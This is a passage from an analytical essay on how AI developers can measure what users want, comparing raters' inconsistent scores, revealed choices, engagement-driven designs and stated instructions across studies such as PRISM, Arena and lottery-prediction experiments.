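When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, people scored them within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

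The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. A developer who treats all raters alike could therefore build a more permissive assistant than the most consistent raters would choose.

Consistency doesn't make the steadier raters right, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. People who score near the top of a scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better preference model. The raters judged requests, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how people judge an assistant's answers.

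They used PRISM, a dataset in which people score replies from AI models, and found 44 cases where someone scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, because the content gave no reason for strong feelings either way. One person scored a routine response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, including a noncommittal answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which was scored 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four of the other five to misreading or confusion about the task.

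The 57% share of non-attitudes applies to cases the researchers picked because the scores conflicted, not to PRISM as a whole. It also depends on their own judgment of which content could support a preference.

### When a changeable answer is still a preference

People may waver over close calls and still judge reliably when one reply is plainly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and think many of the judgments used in RLHF are of this kind. They are concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or supportive.

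A small study suggests that strong preferences between AI answers are more stable than slight ones, though even strong preferences sometimes change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

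In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study of moral choices. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs within and across three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others changed without any clear pattern. An assistant that follows people's preferences should presumably adopt a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but the choices alone may not show which has occurred.

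A preference that varies can still be useful. Someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and developers can measure how weak with the Bradley–Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that the same percentage can arise in other ways. A rater who always picks the reply on the left will also choose A 75% of the time if A appears on the left in three showings out of four. The formula would give both raters the same gap of 1.1 between the replies' scores, although only the first has a preference about the replies.

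### Checks that separate preferences from artefacts

To tell such cases apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same person the same thing under conditions that shouldn't affect the answer.

| Check | What changes | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | Only the date | The person may have no opinion |
| Reword it | The wording, but not the meaning | The wording helped to construct the preference |
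| Reorder it | Which reply comes first | The person is relying on position or another shortcut |

For pairwise choices, each check scores a rater by the share of items asked twice on which her two answers match. Random answers would score about 0.5. For ratings, the researchers suggest counting two answers as a match if they are within, for example, 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Developers could then give less weight to inconsistent raters, or rewrite questions that most people answer inconsistently. They could also compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value to see whether her position is coherent.

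Most preference data sets don't allow these checks because the same person rarely judges the same reply twice. Repeating every item would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. One repeat may not be enough, though. In the example of 20 survey respondents, 7 of the 13 who give the same answer twice are guessing. If everyone were asked a third time, nine or ten people would have given the same answer every time, and three or four of them would still be guessing. Letting raters say that they have no preference would be a cheaper way to catch some of the guessers.

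A rater can also pass every check and still mislead a developer. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently while judging different things. To find that out, a developer has to ask them what they meant or compare patterns of answers across groups.

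## Should users' choices be the standard?

People's judgments of two similar replies may be unreliable, but some choices deserve more weight. A user who opens the same assistant every working day and renews her subscription each month has chosen it many times. If it is poor, she loses time and money, so she has a reason to notice.

Users can also choose an assistant without being able to explain their preferences. A programmer may find one assistant's code easier to work with and keep using that assistant, even if he can't say why. Choices are also hard to fake. Anyone can claim in a survey to value accuracy above charm, but faking that preference through choices would mean paying for a product they like less.

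There is also a moral argument for deferring to users' choices. An evaluator who marks down an assistant that people keep choosing claims to know better than they do what is good for them. In the novelist's case, the evaluator would have to decide that her thumbs-up for the praising reply was a mistake, without knowing what she hopes to get from her book and probably without having read it. Developers know very little about most of their users, so they may do less harm by taking choices at face value than by correcting them.

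### Usage and payment as evidence of quality

Surveys may not be precise enough to distinguish the leading products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in users' satisfaction with the top three chat platforms. Purchases can show finer differences, including some that benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) miss.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied what businesses buy, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay for access to models from many companies. Open models, which any company can run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they consistently made up less than 30% of usage. Demirer and colleagues infer that the closed models differ in ways that the benchmarks don't capture. Buyers also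 chose models near the top of the benchmarks for programming, but much lower-scoring models for role-play and translation.

A business may pay more for a closed model because the answers are better, because the service is reliable, or because the business's software already depends on that model. In a typical month, more than half of the firms used only one model, and most of those that used several gave one of them over 90% of their business. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, demand for a new model rarely comes from customers of rival developers. Customers may stay because they are satisfied or because switching is difficult. The people who read a model's replies are also often not the ones who pay for it.

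Individual users have their own reasons to stay with a model. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), four people described sticking with a familiar model because explaining their background to another one seemed more trouble than any likely gain in performance was worth. One of them said, "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". His assistant's memory benefits him, but his loyalty is weak evidence that it would still be the better assistant if a rival had the same information. OpenRouter's *State of AI*, the company's study of its own records, found groups of early users who kept using a model far longer than later arrivals did, and compared this to Cinderella's glass slipper. But a user who stays because the model fits their needs leaves the same record as one who stays because switching is a nuisance.

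Blind comparisons remove the influence of brand and habit on users' choices. On the website Arena, people enter a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for one, call a tie or reject both. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 128,000 of these votes to estimate what users value. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users differed widely in how much they valued it and in their tastes for features such as length and tables.

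Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that collects replies from ten models and shows each user one. They compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average in their sample. A service that used only the request to choose a reply would win 54% of the time, and one that also used the user's tastes would win 65%. The second service picked models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with Gemini's 70. It would therefore rank lower on a benchmark, although users would be more likely to choose its replies. These win rates are predictions from the estimated tastes, and no user saw the selected replies.

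Votes can rank replies without showing how much any of them is worth. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, treats Arena votes as revealed preferences and estimates that the benefit to the average user rose by 38% to 54% in the year to July 2025. Greater intelligence accounts for 61% of the gain, and most of the rest comes from features such as tone, readability and formatting. Style can matter a good deal to users. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because people missed it after the release of the more intelligent GPT-5. The gain is worth $37 to $53 a month, but to put it in dollars Caoui had to start from a survey-based estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month in 2024.

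### Predicting what people will choose

To act for someone, an assistant needs to know what that person wants. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment compared two ways of informing it, using either the person's earlier choices or a prompt the person wrote. The 267 US adults who took part could look back at their 13 choices while writing their prompts. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 made the predictions.

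| What the prediction used | Share of later choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices, given to Claude | 74% |
| The 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk-taking | 75% |

Claude matched 65% of choices when it knew nothing about the person. The prompt raised this to 71% and the person's earlier choices raised it to 74%, a difference equal to half of what the prompt added. Just two earlier choices matched the prompt's 71% if they came from the harder questions, but reached only 68% if they came from easy questions, which most people answer the same way.

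The problem was more with how people wrote their prompts than with describing preferences in words. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's, and performed about as well as the choices themselves, so a written description can convey the information. In a repeat of the analysis, however, GPT-5.4's prompts did no better than people's own. Fradkin and colleagues report a result similar to Claude's for chat replies. When they described a user's tastes in the prompt, Gemini's predicted win rate was 68%, against 65% for picking among ten models' replies to the same requests. But they inferred those tastes from votes instead of using descriptions written by the users.

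Some people's preferences are harder to describe than others'. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. These preferences are inconsistent under the standard theory of choice, because in both pairs the chance of the larger prize is four-fifths the chance of the smaller. Among people who showed none of the inconsistencies of this kind that Ellis and Huang looked for, choices had no significant advantage over prompts. With each additional inconsistency, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices.

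Predictions based on choices were more accurate for 46% of people and those based on prompts for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants also had to pick which of the two AI agents would act for them, which could affect their bonus. Among those for whom the agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. This complicates the use of choices as the standard, because people's choices between lotteries helped to predict their later choices, but their choice between agents gave almost no indication of which agent predicted them better.

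In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked when people want an AI to draft an email for them. Fifty people who handle email at work judged requests to an imaginary project manager. The 16 requests varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the task was routine. Each person saw 15 pairs and picked the request they would rather have an AI draft a reply to, making 750 comparisons in all. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

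Urgency came first in the rankings but had no overall relation to the choices, which depended mainly on effort. Lai and colleagues turned each kind of evidence into a simple rule for predicting the choices:

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| All four factors equal | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Based on people's choices | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

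Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time. Lai and colleagues conclude that a settings page asking users when they want help would mislead the designer, and that assistants should learn this from users' behaviour instead.

The evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. On average, people ranked urgency 2.06 and effort 2.18, nearly a tie, but the first rule turned this small difference into weights of 40% and 30%. The weights in the third rule seem to come from the same 750 comparisons that Lai and colleagues used to test it, which would make the rule look more accurate than it is. A machine-learning model tested on comparisons it had not seen reached 60.5%, still significantly better than the rule based on rankings, so there is probably a real gap of a few points. The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody had an email to answer or received a draft,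 so picking a request was much like answering a survey question, without the consequences that are supposed to make choices trustworthy.

### The answer key problem

Like Ellis and Huang, Lai and colleagues used people's choices as the reference standard, which favours any rule built from choices. In a reverse experiment, people would write a second set of instructions after the new lotteries, and the AI would have to predict it. The first set might well predict the second better than the lottery choices would, but few people would conclude that instructions are the right standard for judging an assistant. The two real experiments likewise do not show whether an assistant that matches choices is a good one.

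The difference matters whenever a choice is a mistake. In some of Ellis and Huang's easy questions, one lottery was plainly better than the other, with at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum. If a participant reads too quickly and picks the worse lottery, an agent that picks the better one for him loses a mark. On the questions designed to bring out inconsistent choices, an agent gains marks by reproducing them, even though several of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students abandoned their own inconsistent choices after the experimenter explained the problem.

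Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias or a wish to look good could make people's choices differ from what they say they want, and that in such cases a person's "true preferences may be unclear". To decide between the two agents without favouring either, a researcher would need another measure, such as which agent's decisions people would keep after hearing both sets explained and seeing how they turned out.

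### When more use means less value

A stronger objection is that people can keep choosing something they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, assuming the guest loves crisps, when the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

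Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to what is in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value to system 2 of an item the user still wants.
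- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item draws system 1 straight on to the next, whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. It has a chance of 1 − q of being finished after each item, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her after allowing for her time. In the second part, system 2 has had enough but system 1 may carry on. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts gives the expected value of a session, S, and its expected length, T:

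S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 stays away and both are zero. Otherwise, the second formula shows that the number of unwanted items, p/(1 − p), equals T − 1/(1 − q). Putting this into the first formula gives a simpler one:

S = v/(1 − q) − W × T

The first term is the total worth of the items she wanted, and the second is her total loss from the time she spent. A change that lengthens the session therefore makes her worse off whenever it adds less to the first term than to the second. If the change only raises p, the first term stays the same and she loses W on each extra item. If it only raises q, she wanted each extra item and gains v − W from it.

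Kleinberg and colleagues had media feeds in mind, but the items could also be an assistant's replies. Suppose each reply a user wants is worth 2 units to her and her time is worth 1.

| Version of the assistant | q | p | Wanted replies | Unwanted replies | Use (T) | Value to her (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Useful for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
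| Somewhat moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Two of the new versions double her use. One also doubles the value she gets, while the other reduces it to zero, and a developer who measures only conversation length can't tell them apart. If p rises above 0.8, she stops using the assistant, so the developer would see use climb steadily with each change and then suddenly drop to zero.

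An assistant can get more use while giving users less value, even when they don't act on impulse. If p is zero, an assistant that handles a problem in two replies worth 4 units each gives the user 8 − 2 = 6 units, while one that spreads its help over five replies worth 2 units each gives 10 − 5 = 5. The second assistant gets more than twice the use because it takes longer to do a slightly worse job. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the content that maximises use leaves users worse off than the best available content would, it is either more moreish or, as here, holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

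The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, describes a field experiment suggesting that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of people's social media use on average. The share for AI assistants could be quite different. Someone who wants a contract translated usually leaves when the translation is done, and has to type something to keep going, whereas a feed can play the next video by itself. A companion chatbot, or an assistant that ends every reply by offering to continue, may be more like a feed.

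### Can other choices correct the misleading ones?

Those who favour choices as the standard can reply that the model shows a problem with only one measure, length of use, and only under some conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use is nearly harmless when no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. Suppose p is never above 0.05, the value of a reply is always between 1.95 and 2.05, and the user would get four replies per session from the version that is best for her. Their formula then guarantees that with the most-used version she loses at most about 0.5 of the roughly 4 units she could have had. Plenty of work with assistants, such as fixing code, may well meet these conditions.

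A second reply is that developers should look at more kinds of choice. In the table above, both versions with eight replies keep a user whose time is worth 1 unit. A user whose time is worth 1.5 stays away from the very moreish version, because a session is worth 8 − 12 = −4 to her, but she comes to the version that is useful for longer, where a session is worth 16 − 12 = 4. Conversations getting longer while fewer people start them is therefore a sign of moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest adding pauses. People who still want to be there will carry on after a pause, while those who were only drifting may leave.

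People also make choices about their own future behaviour. In the social media experiment, the researchers offered some participants a tool for setting daily time limits. Brookings reports that 89% of them used it, although nobody required or paid them to, and that people were willing to pay to keep it. These decisions to limit use are revealed preferences just as much as an hour of scrolling is.

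Users might also be able to correct an assistant by using it less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose impulses determine how long she stays in a session, but who deliberately decides whether to start one. If the algorithm is designed to prolong sessions, she can get it to offer something better by starting fewer sessions when it offers the wrong thing. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot that chooses which mode to open in. The method requires her to give up some sessions, which the user of a therapy chatbot may be in a poor position to do.

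These replies show that users' choices contain more information than hours of use do, but they also require someone to decide which choices count. When a person sets a 30-minute limit and later overrides it, the record contains two choices, and nothing in the record gives priority to the first. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a theory of welfare that sets aside choices made in conditions where people are likely to err, but identifying those conditions requires evidence other than the choices themselves. An evaluator who relies on that evidence is again overruling some of users' choices.

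Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2 as the real user, so their S leaves out system 1's enjoyment. Even if the four unwanted replies in the example made the user laugh, the model counts them only as lost time. That seems right for someone who regrets the evening, but wrong for someone who merely disapproves of having fun. Someone who defends choices as the standard can fairly ask why the preferences of the self that makes plans should always take priority.

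### Choices and the reasons behind them

Even a deliberate choice that nobody regrets can be hard to interpret. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen challenged the idea that behaviour alone reveals what people prefer. People act from several motives, including manners, duty and their own advantage. In Nuno Martins's summary of the argument, a single ranking of options can't describe what people do unless all these motives coincide.

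In an example from Sen's later work, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely declines because only one is left in the bowl. If there were two, she would take one. This breaks Samuelson's consistency condition, because she chooses nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other, yet table manners easily explain her behaviour. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory defines consistency as a property of choices, without reference to motive, so the theory alone cannot be used to distinguish the polite guest from a confused one.

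A defender of revealed preference can describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and if the description includes this difference, the guest is consistent. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, grants Sen's point that we have to look beyond choices to motives to judge whether someone is inconsistent, but denies that this is a problem for standard utility theory. This may rescue the theory, but it helps a developer less, because a developer who has a record of users' choices still needs to know their motives.

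The developer needs to know why users choose as they do because an assistant has to apply what it learns to new requests. Suppose a user repeatedly picks the longer of two replies. He may want the extra detail, or he may assume that a longer answer is a more careful one, and his choices fit both explanations. If he wants detail, the assistant should keep writing long replies, but if he is using length as a sign of care, it would serve him better by checking its facts and keeping the answer short.

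Experiments can separate some motives without asking people to explain their choices. A developer could show people short, careful replies alongside long, careless ones and see which they pick. Lai and colleagues used a similar method, varying urgency and effort independently, and found an influence that people's own rankings had understated. But people might not want to be swayed by the influences such an experiment finds. A user who learned that he had been rewarding length might be glad for the assistant to keep giving him longer replies, or he might ask it to stop.

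## Should users' statements be the standard?

Users can easily state reasons that are hard to infer from their choices. For example, a user who keeps picking the longer of two replies may like detail or may take length as a sign of care, and he could say which in one sentence.

Users can also describe options that nobody has offered them. If two replies give a doubtful figure with equal confidence, a user who wanted the assistant to admit its uncertainty can pick either or reject both, but the record of her choice won't show what was missing unless she says so. Someone who is learning Spanish because she plans to move to Madrid can state that aim on the first day, whereas a year of clicks might show only that she likes short exercises. People can also use words to set limits on what they will do later, which is the best reason to make statements the standard.

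### Wanting something and wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about a person's own desires. He describes an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Both take the drug, so their behaviour looks the same, but only the first acts against a desire he identifies with.

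Suppose a student asks an assistant on Sunday to teach her statistics without giving her the answers. Late on Wednesday, with homework due in the morning, she asks for the answer to question four. She wants the answer, but she also wants her desire to understand the subject to be stronger. A classmate who never cared about understanding it might send the same message on Wednesday, and the assistant could tell the two apart only by what the student wrote on Sunday.

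Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, make a related distinction between the long-term preferences people express and the immediate desires they often regret. They asked a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI how they aspire to use it.

This doesn't make every statement authoritative. The student's Wednesday request is also a statement, so an assistant that follows her words has two incompatible instructions. A desire about a desire can also be mistaken. For example, she may have copied Sunday's rule from a course handout without caring much about it. People can sometimes show a second-order desire through their choices, as the social media users did when they set themselves time limits, but they could do that only because someone had built the tool. The student could express hers by stating it.

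### What people call important and what they reward

The importance scores and response ratings that Chen and colleagues compared come from PRISM, a data set from late 2023. Participants first scored the importance of seven attributes: being factual and informative, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in line with the participant's own values. They then held a median of six conversations. Up to four models, drawn from 21, answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer, for a total of 29,347 ratings.

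Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same message, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" with ratings 2.1 points lower. The median answer had 57 words, so a longer one was usually a fuller paragraph rather than an essay.

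Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority rewarded it more. They measured each attribute in three ways, and the results differed greatly. In the table, alignment is how many more rating points a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute earned from people whose relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure of an attribute | Example: "factual and informative" | Average alignment |
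|---|---|---|
| One feature counted in the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict readers' impressions | The mix that best predicts which answers seem factual and informative | 0.33 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer | How factual and informative they found that model's answers | 0.85 |

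The first measure probably failed because it didn't capture what people meant by "factual" or "safe". Answers with more numbers and capitalised words hardly seemed more factual to participants, so someone who cared about facts had little reason to prefer them. Answers with more warnings didn't seem safer either. The third measure used the impressions of a separate half of the participants, so nobody's priorities were tested against her own impressions.

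The third measure has other advantages, though. It averages many people's impressions, which removes noise, and it describes a whole model instead of one answer. Models that seemed good on one attribute also tended to seem good on the others, so general quality might have explained the result. To check, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as by testing whether people who valued safety favoured the models that others found creative. Average alignment, which was 0.93 when they tested this measure alone, fell to −0.06. The priorities therefore contain some specific information about what people reward, although even 0.85 points is small beside the effect of length.

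### Requests about length

Participants could write comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length. They found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of people and at least one for longer answers from 24%. Their search rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, mostly the explicit ones.

The requests predicted later ratings. The estimated weight on length was 3.5 points lower for someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation than for someone who had made no request about length. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length.

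The comparison slightly favours the requests, because people wrote them after reading answers from the same models but set their priorities before any conversation. It would be fairer to ask people directly about length at the start. The result is still a reason for developers to ask about specific features instead of relying on a slider marked "helpful".

Information about a person barely improved predictions of which answers they would rate higher. A general model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better general model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

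People's past ratings were hardly more useful than their statements. Using weights learned from a person's other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and only one of six direct comparisons clearly favoured past ratings over stated priorities. Six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste. People seemed to differ consistently in how much they rewarded length, but weights estimated from half of someone's conversations barely correlated with those from the other half. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent.

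### The same people, two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. The share who used AI language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when participants saw the description of a good AI they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

That looks far steadier than the survey answers Converse studied, but the test was easier. People may accept a text because they are told it is theirs, as most workers in Wu's experiment accepted replies they had rejected. Nearly half of the returning participants also edited their descriptions when given the chance. Asking them to write a new description before showing them the old one would have tested their consistency better.

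Participants then talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which. Before the conversations diverged, they chose the best of four answers to the same opening message.

| Version of the assistant | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings and adapted to this person's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
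| No extra training, but given a written profile of the person | 17.7% |

The profiles were not people's own statements, so the result does not show that ratings are a better guide than words. Some profiles listed only demographic facts, such as age and employment. Others added a summary by the AI model GPT-4o, which drew on the person's earlier conversations and ratings as well as on what the person had written. The version with a profile also wrote the shortest answers, and its disadvantage in people's choices was no longer statistically significant once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. They add that larger models would probably make better use of a profile. The small advantage of individual over pooled training agrees with what Chen and colleagues found.

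Participants also scored ways of personalising an assistant on usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Methods that used explicit input averaged 74 out of 100, against 53 for methods that inferred preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Participants found stating preferences and rating answers the most acceptable. This supports letting people say what they want, but the scores are themselves stated preferences, so they won't be decisive for someone who distrusts such statements.

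### Can a survey predict a reader's taste?

Literary taste should be a good place to look for individual differences. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

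A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of the rest. The best method that used survey answers predicted about 62%. Part of that 62% may come from tastes that most readers share, because the method adjusted a common model using each person's answers.

The gap between the two figures is probably exaggerated. Chung and colleagues tested the stronger model on ten choices at a time and reported the stage of training that scored best on those same choices. With only ten choices, luck can make a stage look much better than it is. They selected the survey-based model in a similar way, but on hundreds of choices, where luck matters less. A simpler model trained on each reader's own choices also reached about 62% without this selection.

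Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have asked the wrong questions, that 60 readers may have been too few, or that the answers may have contained unhelpful or contradictory information. The first explanation is plausible because the survey asked how much readers value a gripping plot, but a 150-word passage has little room for one. A reader could answer truthfully and still have no chance to act on her answer.

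### Are general statements empty?

Stated priorities can be too abstract to rule anything out. Someone could defend both the frank and the praising reply to the novelist as "helpful". In PRISM, participants on average rated the importance of helpfulness at about 90 out of 100 and factuality at 89, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same score.

Some of these scores may also reflect what sounds good. Few people would tell a researcher that facts don't matter, and giving a high score has no consequences for them, which is also the condition that produces hypothetical bias. Such inflation is less of a problem for comparing people, since the differences between them stay the same if everyone adds ten points to factuality. It matters more to a developer who uses the average scores to decide what to improve first.

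Many people also can't describe what drives their choices. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the prompts people wrote predicted their choices less well than their earlier choices did. *Drift* (2025), which presents a method for personalising AI models, warns that PRISM participants' self-descriptions may not match the preferences they applied when rating responses.

In the PRISM results, people's reasons for preferring an answer closely matched their impressions of it but had little relation to its measurable features. Longer answers also seemed more factual and informative. A person who says she chose an answer because it was informative may therefore be right about what she wanted but unaware that the answer's length helped make it seem informative.

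If a user says she wants informative answers but rates longer ones higher because she mistakes length for information, her statement would be a better guide than her rating. A developer who followed the ratings would make the answers longer rather than more informative. The data can't show how often length misled people, since longer answers often do contain more information.

A poor match between words and ratings can therefore mean that a preference was badly measured, not that it was absent. The priorities in PRISM matched other people's impressions of the corresponding attribute but not of a different one, which we should not expect if the priorities were empty. But bad measurement can't explain every mismatch, because a researcher who keeps trying new measures will eventually find a match by luck. Chen and colleagues added their three-way comparison after writing their analysis plan,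 so it needs repeating on other data.

Researchers can also make a user's statement vaguer when they categorize it. For *What 81,000 people*, a collection of interviews about AI, Anthropic used its model Claude to sort what each person wanted into one main category, although it allowed several categories for people's worries. Suppose someone said she wanted help with paperwork so that she could spend more time with her children. A single label such as "saving time" would leave out her reason, even though learning such reasons is an advantage of interviews over click data.

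### Preferences about who decides

Some users' statements are about how much an assistant should decide. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people about four designs for an adviser, in a health scenario and a finance scenario. The designs came from a moral debate about whether good outcomes matter more than people's control over their decisions. Two of them, "outcome efficacy" and "outcome expectancy", represented the concern with outcomes. Under "complete agency", the adviser only gives information, and under "guided agency", it also makes a recommendation.

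Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred to get only information from an AI, but wanted a recommendation as well from a human expert. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes the paper's discussion, where Wiesenfeld and Nov ask whether AI should follow such stated preferences or the ones people reveal in practice. They point out that many people use AI systems that make decisions for them, despite this "overwhelming preference for agency-preserving designs".

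The two facts may not conflict. The people who use such systems may not be the ones who answered the survey, and someone can let an AI book a restaurant while refusing to let it choose her medical treatment. A direct test would ask people whether they would delegate a particular decision, then give the same people the chance to do so.

People's answers to scenarios may also differ from what they want when they face a real decision. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* tries to reconcile conflicting studies of AI and human advice by separating out those in which people only evaluate an adviser's writing, as bystanders would.

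Even accurate answers would give a developer only a general rule. Suppose someone uses an assistant to compare two mortgages and then asks which one it would recommend. An assistant built to give only information would refuse. Refusing would match what most people in the study preferred but go against this user's request.

People can like an adviser without giving it permission to act for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people could prefer an AI adviser even if it did not recommend the option that best fitted their measured values. When people considered the same advisers for roles with more autonomy, more of them opted out. Even matching both their decisions and their reasons did not guarantee that an adviser would be accepted in such a role. If a user has let an assistant draft her emails, the assistant still needs her permission to send them.

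### Why instructions have a stronger claim

A stated priority describes a user's general taste, while an instruction tells the assistant what to do. If a user rates the importance of concise answers at 80 out of 100 but then rates long answers higher, her first score described her taste poorly. If she instead writes "answer in two sentences" and receives five paragraphs, the assistant has disobeyed her, even if she enjoys reading them and rates them highly.

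A user has more reason to mean an instruction than a survey answer, because she will have to live with the result. The instruction is also usually about something that is hers to decide, such as her email or her novel. An assistant that ignores it is overruling the person it works for, while a researcher who doubts a survey score is only questioning a piece of evidence.

Instructions still need interpretation because, as Gabriel points out, what people ask for can differ from what they intend. A user may put "answer in two sentences" in her settings in March and ask for a full review of a contract in June. She probably wrote the setting for quick questions. The later, more specific request should normally prevail because she made it with this contract in mind.

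Under the same rule, the assistant would give the student the answer on Wednesday night. The case would be different if she had written on Sunday, "Don't give me the answers, even if I ask," because that instruction anticipates the Wednesday request. If any later request automatically cancelled it, she would have no way to set a limit on herself. The assistant could remind her of what she wrote and offer a hint, or ask whether she has changed her mind. If she had said only that she hoped to get better at statistics, she would have left the method open, and an answer with the working shown might serve that aim well enough.

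## Is flattery a fault if users choose it?

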